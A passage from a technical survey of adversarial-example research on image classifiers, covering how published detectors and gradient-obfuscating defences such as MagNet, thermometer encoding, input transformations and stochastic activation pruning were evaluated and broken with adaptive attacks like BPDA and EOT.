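Dropout held up best overall. The first attack put the uncertainty score into G, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The score is computed from probabilities, so this attack failed for the same reason as the probability-based objectives of 2016. An evaluation that stopped there would have overestimated the defence. The second attack sampled several copies of the network, each with a fixed dropout pattern, and minimised the sum of their logit margins instead of the score. If all the copies confidently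 agree on the wrong class, the uncertainty is low. The attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

Evading dropout required larger changes than evading the other detectors. On MNIST the changes were almost noticeable to people, and on CIFAR-10 the distance rose to 1.1, or about five brightness levels per colour value, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call 3.68 the largest distance that any of the defences required, although they report 3.81 for density on MNIST. But the density detector was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

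### Why combining weak defences did not help

If one detector adds a little robustness, several might add a lot. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three such combinations in June, starting with feature squeezing. Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so their attack followed the gradients for the original and the smoothed image only. It restarted from random points and kept images that happened to pass the full detector. It succeeded on every image, at these mean L2 distances:

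| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer brightness levels alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10 the combined detector looks easier to evade than rounding alone. But an image that evades the combined detector must usually also fool the network after rounding, so the distance of 0.945 for rounding alone is probably too high. The search had no gradient for the rounding step and must have missed closer adversarial examples.

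The next combination was an ensemble of a general classifier and many specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. Disagreement among the members was meant to reveal an attack. The attack summed the losses of all the relevant members and made them agree on the target for every image, at a mean distance of 2.50. He et al. reported that the ensemble increased the distance by 81%, but they seem to have compared a targeted attack with an untargeted one, so the ensemble's own effect was probably smaller.

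Finally, they pooled the detectors of Gong, Metzen and Feinman (the density version) on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. To attack the pool, they only had to replace D(x) in the formula for G with the largest of the three detector logits. The distance rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

He and colleagues suggest that the pool was weak because examples made to evade one detector often evade another. Their measurements support this only in part. Examples made against Gong's or Metzen's detector evaded the density detector at least 92% of the time, but those made against Gong's evaded Metzen's only 43% of the time, and those made against Metzen's evaded Gong's only 51% of the time. Examples made against the density detector evaded the other two about a fifth of the time. The attack also does not need transfer, because it uses the combined objective to search for an image that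 satisfies all three conditions at once. Pooling helps only if few such images lie close to the original.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues the opposite, that weak defences can complement one another if they are numerous and varied enough. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed version of the data, and combines their predictions. He and colleagues did not test an ensemble this large and varied, though an attacker can add more terms to the objective in the same way.

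### The case that detection raises the cost

Xu and colleagues replied to the attack on feature squeezing by He and colleagues by testing it on their own MNIST network with a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when untargeted, and on 44% and 24% for two kinds of target. It took about 20 seconds per image, about 60 times as long as the original L2 attack, and many of the resulting images looked obviously altered. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to an L∞ budget of 0.3, the success rate was at most 1%.

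The attack does need extra computation and distortion, but the 1% is weak evidence of robustness because the attack minimises L2 distance, and clipping its results afterwards is not the same as searching within an L∞ budget. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, later got past the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion by using only stronger settings for existing attacks.

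Xu and colleagues also proposed choosing the rounding threshold at random, which cut the three success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who optimised against three possible thresholds raised them to 47%, 35% and 29%, with larger distortions. For the hardest target, the randomised detector did slightly worse than the fixed one.

### MagNet and the secret detector

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, conceded that an attacker who knew every detail of the defence would defeat it. They relied on secrecy instead, and compared a randomly chosen defence to a cryptographic key. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce ordinary images from a simplified internal representation. It rejects an image that an autoencoder reproduces badly, and otherwise passes the reproduction to the classifier in place of the image. When Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack targeted the classifier without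 MagNet, MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.5% of the resulting examples on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

To test whether hiding the choice of autoencoder protects a classifier, Meng and Chen trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and picked one at random for each test. They left out the rejection step because the existing attack could not handle it. Accuracy was almost zero when the attacker had used the same autoencoder, above 90% when the attacker had used a different one, and just over 80% when the choice was random. An attacker who guesses one autoencoder is wrong seven times in eight, and seven-eighths of 92.5% is 81%, which matches the last figure. The test therefore covered only an attacker who prepares for one of the eight.

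In November, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, prepared for many. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and attacked all of them together:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ(x′) is autoencoder j's reconstruction of the image, Dⱼ is the corresponding detector's score, and τⱼ is its threshold. The attackers set their thresholds to reject 1% of ordinary images, stricter than the defender's 0.1%, so that their examples would pass the real detectors by a margin. A small κ of 1 helped the examples transfer.

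The examples fooled the defender's separate set of autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The mean distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The comparison with cryptography fails because autoencoders trained for the same task are similar enough for attacks to transfer, whereas knowing one key does not help an attacker guess another. Secrecy had also done little to protect earlier detectors. A limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time against Grosse and colleagues' extra class, with changes only 4% larger than on an undefended network.

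### Detection compared with classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector would also yield a good classifier. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. One can then build a classifier that is robust on x within ε/2:

1. Given an altered image x̂ within ε/2 of x, run the detector and use its label if it accepts x̂.
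2. Otherwise, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always finds an image, because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is correct. Conversely, a classifier robust within ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust within ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. The option to reject therefore at most doubles the perturbation size that a defence can withstand.

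Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. Of 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than any known in 2021. Four of them appear here:

| Detector | Images and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
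| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

These figures treat results against fixed attacks as worst-case claims, which not every detector paper had made. The search in step 2 is also far too slow to run on a real network, so a strong detector would be consistent with the theorem if slow classifiers can be more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they can, because robustness seems to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computation. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and one detector has 37% at 8/255.

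### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose detectors, and many now test whether they detect attacks they were not trained on. *FeatureLens* (2025) feeds image features to small classifiers and tests them across several attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for models that process images and text, and also tests across datasets. These tests are useful in practice, but detecting a new attack is easier than resisting one designed to evade the detector.

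Other work includes the detector in the attack, as Carlini and Wagner recommended. *GraphRectify* (2026) attacks the classifier and the detector together in its final evaluation. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD examples, reports strong results on four other attacks and also tests it against attackers who know about it. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detection can remain as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

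*USAD* (2026), a statistical detector that compares sets of images, uses an objective much like the one from 2017. Within an L∞ budget, the attacker maximises:

Σᵢ J(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) − STAT

where STAT is the detector's statistic for the altered images. As written, the two terms have equal weight. If one is much larger than the other, the attack may neglect the smaller and fail even though evasive examples exist, much as the first attack on dropout did. A stronger test would also vary the weight.

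## Non-differentiable defences and the approximate backward pass

When He and colleagues searched for adversarial examples against feature squeezing in 2017, they had to work around its rounding step, which has no useful gradient. Later that year, other defenders put similar steps in front of the classifier, and some expected the missing gradient to stop attackers. In February 2018 Athalye and colleagues showed that an approximate gradient is usually enough to break such defences.

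### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues took all their targets from one conference, ICLR 2018, which kept them from picking only defences that looked weak. In a talk later that year, they counted 13 defence papers at the conference. They were left with nine after excluding the papers with mathematical guarantees and the one on ensemble adversarial training, which claims robustness only against black-box attacks.

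If a paper claimed robustness on both MNIST and a harder dataset, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked its defence only on the harder one. On ImageNet they took 1,000 random test images and tried to make the model classify each as a randomly chosen class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they counted any wrong label as a success. They first reproduced the accuracy each paper had reported against its own, weaker attacks, and showed their results to the papers' authors.

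Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The two that held up both train the network on adversarial examples.

The paper appeared on 1 February 2018, three days after the conference announced which papers it had accepted. An early version covered eight defences and reported completely breaking seven of them. The final version adds a ninth, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, which does not obfuscate its gradients. It also counts Defense-GAN as only partly broken, because the original attack worked only if that defence carried out one of its steps perfectly.

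### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

By the paper's definition, a defence obfuscates its gradients when moving an image in the direction of the gradient does not help to make it adversarial. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defence contains a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or its arithmetic is numerically unstable.
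- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices. A gradient computed for one choice may not suit another.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. They often arise when a defence runs a network many times in a loop before classifying the image, which amounts to one extremely deep network.

Thermometer encoding, input transformations and local intrinsic dimensionality shatter the gradient. Of the other four broken defences, two pass the image through a generative model and two are randomised. The attackers broke the randomised ones by averaging gradients over many random draws. The categories overlap, since some of the input transformations are also random.

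Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients a kind of gradient masking in their final abstract. In their talk, however, they answered "no" to the question of whether this was just gradient masking, arguing that seven of nine defences would not have relied on a problem that was already known. This argument concerns what the defenders knew and does not separate the two concepts. They differ in cause, since training alone can also mask gradients.

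### Running the defence forwards and a stand-in backwards

Many of these defences have the form f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessing step and f is an ordinary network. Back-propagation first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to g(x), then multiplies it by the derivative of g. If g is a step function, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the product is also zero, even though the gradient with respect to g(x) is usable.

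A preprocessing step has to leave the picture recognisable, so g(x) is close to x. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is therefore a fair approximation of g, and its derivative is 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, runs the real g on the way forward and treats it as the identity on the way back:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker preprocesses the current image, computes the classifier's input gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image. The gradient is only approximately right, but over many iterations the errors average out well enough to produce an adversarial example.

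The identity function cannot replace g in the backward pass if g changes the format of the data. The general form of BPDA instead back-propagates through any smooth function h that roughly imitates g. Athalye and colleagues note that this can help even against a fully differentiable network, if the gradient of h is more useful than the true one.

### An example with eight brightness levels

Suppose g reduces each pixel to three bits, which gives eight evenly spaced levels: 0, 0.143, 0.286, 0.429, 0.571 and so on up to 1. The image is a single pixel with value 0.32, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.2. The network gives the correct label whenever it receives a value below 0.45.

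Every value between about 0.22 and 0.35 rounds to 0.286. A tiny change to the pixel therefore has no effect, the true gradient is zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. But the network's loss, computed at 0.286, rises with brightness, so BPDA brightens the pixel. With steps of 0.05, the search goes as follows:

| Steps taken | Pixel | Value after rounding | Label with the defence | Label without it |
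|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.286 | correct | correct |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.429 | correct | correct |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.429 | correct | correct |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.429 | correct | wrong |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.571 | wrong | wrong |

The fourth row shows why the substitution should be used only on the backward pass. If the attacker used the identity in both directions, they would be attacking the undefended network. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change would then stop at 0.47, the defence would round this down to 0.429, and the experimenter would record the attack as a failure. With the real rounding in the forward pass, the label is still correct at 0.47, so the search continues to 0.52.

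The forward pass also determines where the attacker measures the network's slope, which matters when the slope varies from place to place. When Athalye and colleagues replaced g on both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend, which uses a generative model, and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, started from the linear explanation of adversarial examples that their co-author Goodfellow had proposed in 2014. Their defence replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so a pixel of 0.66 becomes:

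1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0

An ordinary first layer multiplies the pixel by one weight, so its response to brightness is a straight line. With the encoding, the layer has a separate weight for each entry, so its response can rise at one threshold and fall at the next. The encoding also hides small changes. Brightening the pixel from 0.66 to 0.69 doesn't change the row, but at 0.71 the seventh entry switches from 0 to 1.

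PGD cannot run directly on a discrete code, so Buckman and colleagues designed logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), an attack that searches over the codes. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under this attack. When they also trained the network on examples from seven steps of LS-PGA, it kept 80%.

The 80% accuracy was doubtful even before anyone devised a better attack. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered it to 67%, a larger drop than LS-PGA had achieved using the defended network's own weights.

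The encoding turns one number into ten, so Athalye and colleagues needed the general form of BPDA. Their stand-in is:

h(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For a pixel of 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up recovers the real code. (The paper says to round down, but that would turn every entry into 0.)

The stand-in is crude because its slope is 1 for the six entries that are already on and 0 for the seventh, which a brighter pixel would switch on next. It probably works because neighbouring entries have similar effects on the network, so the network's slope with respect to the sixth entry is roughly its slope with respect to the seventh.

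Without adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, so the encoding alone gave no measurable protection. For the adversarially trained version, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy under LS-PGA. BPDA then lowered it to 20% in the early version of their paper and 30% in the final one.

PGD adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% accuracy at this budget, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the comparatively weak attack used to generate the training examples. Training on FGSM examples gives a similar result.

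### Input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the adversarial change from an ImageNet picture before classifying it. They tested five transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling cuts 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels out of a 224 by 224 image, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction leaves three bits per colour value, as in the example above.
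- JPEG compression saves the image at quality 75 out of 100 and reopens it.
- Total variation minimisation drops each pixel with a probability of one half, then builds the smoothest image that roughly agrees with the remaining ones.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels. For each patch, it looks up the ten most similar in a database of a million clean patches and picks one at random.

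"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" favours total variation minimisation and image quilting, partly because they are non-differentiable. It argues that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and randomised, and dismisses median filtering as probably weak because an attacker can back-propagate through it. It also counts it against adversarial training that the resulting network is differentiable. By this standard, masking the gradient is a purpose of the defence.

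The transformations did well in their experiments, especially on networks trained on transformed images. The table gives accuracy for three of them and for ensemble adversarial training:

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
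| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The changes had a normalised size of 0.06, meaning that their L2 length was 6% of the image's. At a normalised size of 0.01, the strongest transformations kept over 60% accuracy.

The attacker in these tests had the network's weights but did not know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues call this a gray-box attack. In BPDA's terms, the attacker replaced g with the identity on both passes, the version that fails in the one-pixel example.

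Athalye and colleagues put the transformation back into the forward pass. They used BPDA with the identity for four of the transformations and averaged gradients over random crops for the fifth. Guo and colleagues had argued that quilting is hard to approximate with a differentiable function because it cuts and joins patches. BPDA does not need to model those steps, because a quilted image still looks like the original and the identity can therefore replace quilting on the backward pass.

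The final version of the paper gives an accuracy of 0% for the strongest transformation. The early version had reported 0.5%, for changes with a root mean square of 0.007, or just under two brightness levels. In an image whose own root mean square is 0.5, that is a normalised size of 0.014, similar to the size at which Guo and colleagues had measured more than 60%. (The early version converts 0.007 to a normalised 0.0003. This cannot be right, because pixel values never exceed 1 and so the normalised size cannot be below 0.007.)

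Guo and colleagues said in correspondence that they had included cropping, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression only as baselines. This is fair but does not affect the result, because the attack also broke the two transformations they favoured. They also suggested that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the defender carries it out.

No experiment in either paper settles the second point. If the secret is the random choice of patches, an attacker can make similar random choices and look for a change that works for most of them. If the secret is the patch database, it is more like MagNet's secret autoencoders, which failed because the attackers could train similar ones. Quilting with an unknown database might still resist attack better than MagNet did, since nobody tested whether adversarial examples transfer from one database to another.

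The dispute is partly about what Guo and colleagues claimed. They measured robustness only against an attacker unaware of the transformation, and BPDA does not contradict those measurements. But they also argued that the defence would be hard to attack for someone who knew both the network and the transformation, which BPDA refuted.

The attack was also incomplete, because it broke each transformation separately, while Guo and colleagues got their best gray-box result against DeepFool, 51.5%, by combining three. In the talk, Athalye and colleagues conceded that they had attacked the parts of some defences one at a time, but answered, citing He and colleagues, that combining weak defences does not usually produce an effective one. That answer is convincing for these transformations. Each step roughly preserves the image, so the whole chain does too, and the identity can approximate it.

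### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked for a property that distinguishes adversarial images from ordinary ones. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how an image's neighbours are spread around it. Let r₁ to rₖ be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, in increasing order. The estimate is:

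LID(x) = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / rₖ) for i from 1 to k)

Suppose an image has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking logarithms gives −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, and the LID is the negative reciprocal of that, 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and the LID is 12.5. A high value means that the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, which is typical of points scattered through a space of many dimensions.

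Ma and colleagues computed one LID value for each layer of the network from the distances between that layer's outputs. These values were markedly higher for adversarial images from existing attacks than for normal images, and a logistic regression trained on them could separate the two.

The researchers also tested an attack that tried to lower the LID, by minimising:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + α · (ℓ(x′) + LID-loss(x′))

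Here ℓ is the usual loss for causing a misclassification, LID-loss falls as the LID values fall, and α weights both losses relative to the distance. The attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues point out that this failure was due more to the search than to the detector, because the attack had no limit on distance.

They trace the failure to the choice of neighbours. The formula has a derivative, but it reflects only the distances to the current nearest neighbours. As x′ moves, other images take their place, and the search may need to move towards a quite different group. Gradient descent therefore produced images that the network still classified correctly or that the detector flagged.

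Athalye and colleagues left the detector out of the attack here and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, without using BPDA. They tested two detectors, one that Ma and colleagues had trained on examples from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and one that they had trained themselves on FGSM examples. Within an L∞ budget of 0.015 on CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered test images. If a flagged image counts as a success for the defender, the classifier and detector together handled only about 5% of the images correctly.

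High confidence probably helps adversarial examples evade the detector because it was trained on examples just past a class boundary, with few clean images nearby. An example well inside the wrong class may have neighbours arranged much like those of a real member of that class. Athalye and colleagues conclude that a high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a general property of adversarial examples.

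Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reached a similar view in March in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They varied the confidence of adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and also tested examples made on a different network. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) was ineffective at characterising the examples from the other network.

Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had never meant their detector as a defence. Both versions of the study still include it among the defences that rely on obfuscated gradients. Without it, the final count would be six of eight defences relying on obfuscated gradients, with five of the six completely broken.

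### Straight-through gradients in a model from 2026

BPDA assumes that the stand-in's gradient stays useful from one step to the next. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a model for which this assumption often fails. The model is an adversarially trained network with an added module that assigns each image to the class with the nearest prototype, a list of features typical of that class. The module mixes prototypes stored during training with prototypes computed from the current batch, whose images it groups by the labels from the network's ordinary last layer.

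Choosing a label is a discrete step with a derivative of zero. To train the module, Wang uses a straight-through estimator, which takes the hard labels on the forward pass and the softmax probabilities on the backward pass. BPDA makes the same substitution, but here the defender has built it in, so an attacker who runs PGD on the model gets the approximate gradient without extra work.

Wang argues that this gradient is not enough because the forward pass is discontinuous. If a small step changes the label that the last layer gives an image, the image joins another group, the prototypes shift abruptly, and the gradient from the previous step no longer applies. An early design that used only the batch prototypes appeared robust, but Wang found that this apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

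The remedy, the Mixed Surrogate Attack, runs gradient attacks on two smooth models in place of the real one. One is the network with its ordinary last layer, and the other is a copy of the module that uses softmax probabilities on both the forward and backward passes. Wang then tests the resulting images on the real model. Athalye and colleagues had found that substituting on both passes was ineffective against some defences, so Wang also attacks the real model with random search, which needs no gradient, and reports the lowest accuracy from any of these attacks.

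On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the module raised the robust accuracy of four networks by between 1.6 and 5.6 points. The strongest network went from 74.1% to 76.4%. Part of the gain may come from the testing method, because the gradient attacks target the original networks directly but reach the new ones only through stand-ins, and so may miss more of the new networks' errors. To save computation, Wang also used a quarter of the test images and 40 steps per attack instead of 100 for both the original and new networks. A better attack on the real model could remove an improvement of about two points.

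## Randomised defences and defences that use a generative model

This section covers the remaining four defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. Two make random choices each time they classify an image. The other two rebuild the image with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in its training set.

### Averaging over the random choices

A randomised classifier draws a transformation t, such as a small shift, and classifies t(x) instead of x. An attacker can compute the gradient for one draw, but the defence will draw again when it classifies the altered image. The attacker therefore needs to raise the average loss over all draws:

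E[J(t(x), y)] = Σₜ p(t) · J(t(x), y)

Here p(t) is the probability of each transformation. These probabilities do not depend on the image, so the attacker can differentiate the sum term by term:

∇ₓ E[J(t(x), y)] = Σₜ p(t) · ∇ₓJ(t(x), y) = E[∇ₓJ(t(x), y)]

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates this average by drawing a few transformations at each step, back-propagating through each one and averaging the resulting gradients. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of draws and on how much the gradients vary, but not on how many transformations exist.

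For example, suppose an image has three pixels in a ring, and the defence rotates them by zero, one or two places with equal probability. The classifier computes the score 3a − b + c − 1.7 from the rotated pixels a, b and c, and is wrong if the score is positive. For the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the score is −0.2 under every rotation, so the classifier is always right. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.1.

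| Rotation | Gradient | Score after a step along the first gradient | Score after a step along the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, −1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| one place | (−1, 1, 3) | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| two places | (1, 3, −1) | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The first gradient has the signs (+, −, +), and a step in that direction fools the classifier only when the defence does not rotate the image. The average gradient is (1, 1, 1), so a step along it brightens all three pixels. This step is a weaker attack on the unrotated image, but it fools the classifier under every rotation.

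*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which introduced EOT, tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. The classifier gave the altered images the target label in 96.4% of random rotations, shifts, rescalings and changes of brightness. A 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial texture was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in only two. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image, so randomness in a defence can somewhat increase the change an attacker has to make.

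### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) put two random steps in front of an ordinary ImageNet network. The defence enlarges a 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. The defence needs no retraining, and it lowered the accuracy of four networks on ordinary images by between 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points.

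Xie and colleagues tested three attackers: one who did not know about the random steps, one who attacked a single fixed pattern, and one who attacked 21 fixed patterns together. The table gives the accuracy of a defended Inception v3, on images that the undefended network classified correctly:

| Attack | Unaware of the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 10 brightness levels | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
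| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.6% on the 21 patterns but 62.9% on newly drawn ones, so the attack had overfitted to its fixed set. The same happened in a smaller experiment with four possible positions, one pixel apart. The network's accuracy in the fourth position was 70.2% on examples that fooled it in the other three.

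DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack stop just past a class boundary, where a shift of one pixel can restore the correct label. This probably explains the results that Xie and colleagues took as evidence that random patterns destroy adversarial changes. It probably also explains why FGSM, a much cruder attack that changes the image by the full amount allowed, lowered accuracy the most.

An attack on all 12,528 patterns would be stronger, but Xie and colleagues called it "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge. EOT does not need every pattern. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step, which also kept the attack from overfitting to a fixed set. With an L∞ budget of 0.031, they lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0% and made the classifier assign every image its randomly chosen target label.

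They counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image in all ten trials. An image that fools the defence 90% of the time would pass this test 35% of the time, so their examples must have worked under almost every pattern. The defence had come second in the NIPS 2017 competition, where attackers could not see the defences.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, moved the randomness inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning, or SAP, switches off random neurons in each layer of an already trained network. It draws neurons repeatedly, with probabilities proportional to the size of their activations, and sets to zero any neuron that it never draws. It divides each surviving activation by the neuron's chance of survival, which leaves the average unchanged.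 If a neuron has a probability p in a single draw, its chance of surviving r draws is:

q = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities in a single draw are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With four draws, the last neuron survives with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, and if it does, its activation becomes 1/0.34 = 2.9.

Dhillon and colleagues used as many draws as the layer has neurons and averaged the network's output over many passes. SAP lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 89.8% to 83.3%. They then ran an iterative attack that averaged ten gradients per step, a form of EOT. With changes of up to 4 brightness levels, SAP kept 76.7% accuracy, compared with 31.0% for the undefended network under an attack made for that network.

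Adversarial images made on the undefended network, however, reduced SAP's accuracy to 50.8%. An attacker who ignored the defence did much better than one who used its gradients, which suggests that the gradients were masked. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP directly.

Athalye and colleagues describe the original evaluation of SAP as a single gradient step, but this description does not match the March 2018 version of the SAP paper. Their own attack averaged ten gradients per step and corrected a numerical instability caused by dividing by survival probabilities close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

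That result did not hold for SAP as its inventors had specified it. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), one of SAP's inventors and one of the attackers, found that the attackers' re-implementation had left out the averaging over forward passes. Carlini, who wrote the re-implementation, had doubled the number of draws to reach the published clean accuracy of about 83% without averaging. This left more neurons switched on and so weakened the defence.

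Dhillon and Carlini restored the prescribed number of draws and averaged each output over 100 passes. The 2018 attack then reached its target class less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps at a budget of 0.031. Examples made on the undefended network and used against the defended one reached their target class 70% of the time, so the defence was still masking gradients.

This led them to develop a new attack using BPDA. It runs the network with SAP on the forward pass and back-propagates through the original network, with no neurons switched off. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion was therefore right, but for more than two years the published evidence for it came from a weakened copy of the defence.

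The erratum does not explain in detail why averaging failed, but the derivation of EOT suggests a reason. It assumes that the probabilities do not depend on the image, and in SAP they do, because changing a pixel changes the activations and so each neuron's chance of survival. Back-propagation through one draw treats the set of survivors as fixed and misses this effect. The loss is larger with fewer draws, as the four-neuron layer shows:

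| Activation | Chance of survival, 4 draws | Value if it survives | Chance of survival, 8 draws | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 3.9 | 0.94 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3.4 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

With four draws, the surviving values are much closer together than the original activations, so much of the difference between a strong neuron and a weak one lies in how likely each is to survive. With eight draws, as in the faulty copy, the surviving values are closer to the originals and the gradient misses less. The original network is a good substitute because its activations are the averages that SAP preserves in each layer.

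Dhillon and Carlini warn against using BPDA in every attack, since it often weakens them. They also point out that the need for a different number of draws should have revealed the mistake at once, and that they could trace it only because both teams had released their code.

### PixelDefend

A defence can also use a generative model to remove an adversarial change, by replacing the input with a similar image to which the model gives a high probability. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) hypothesised that adversarial examples are improbable images, unlike anything in the training data. They measured probability with a PixelCNN, a network that works through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of the predicted probabilities of its colour values. Adversarial images from several attacks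 were much less probable than ordinary ones.

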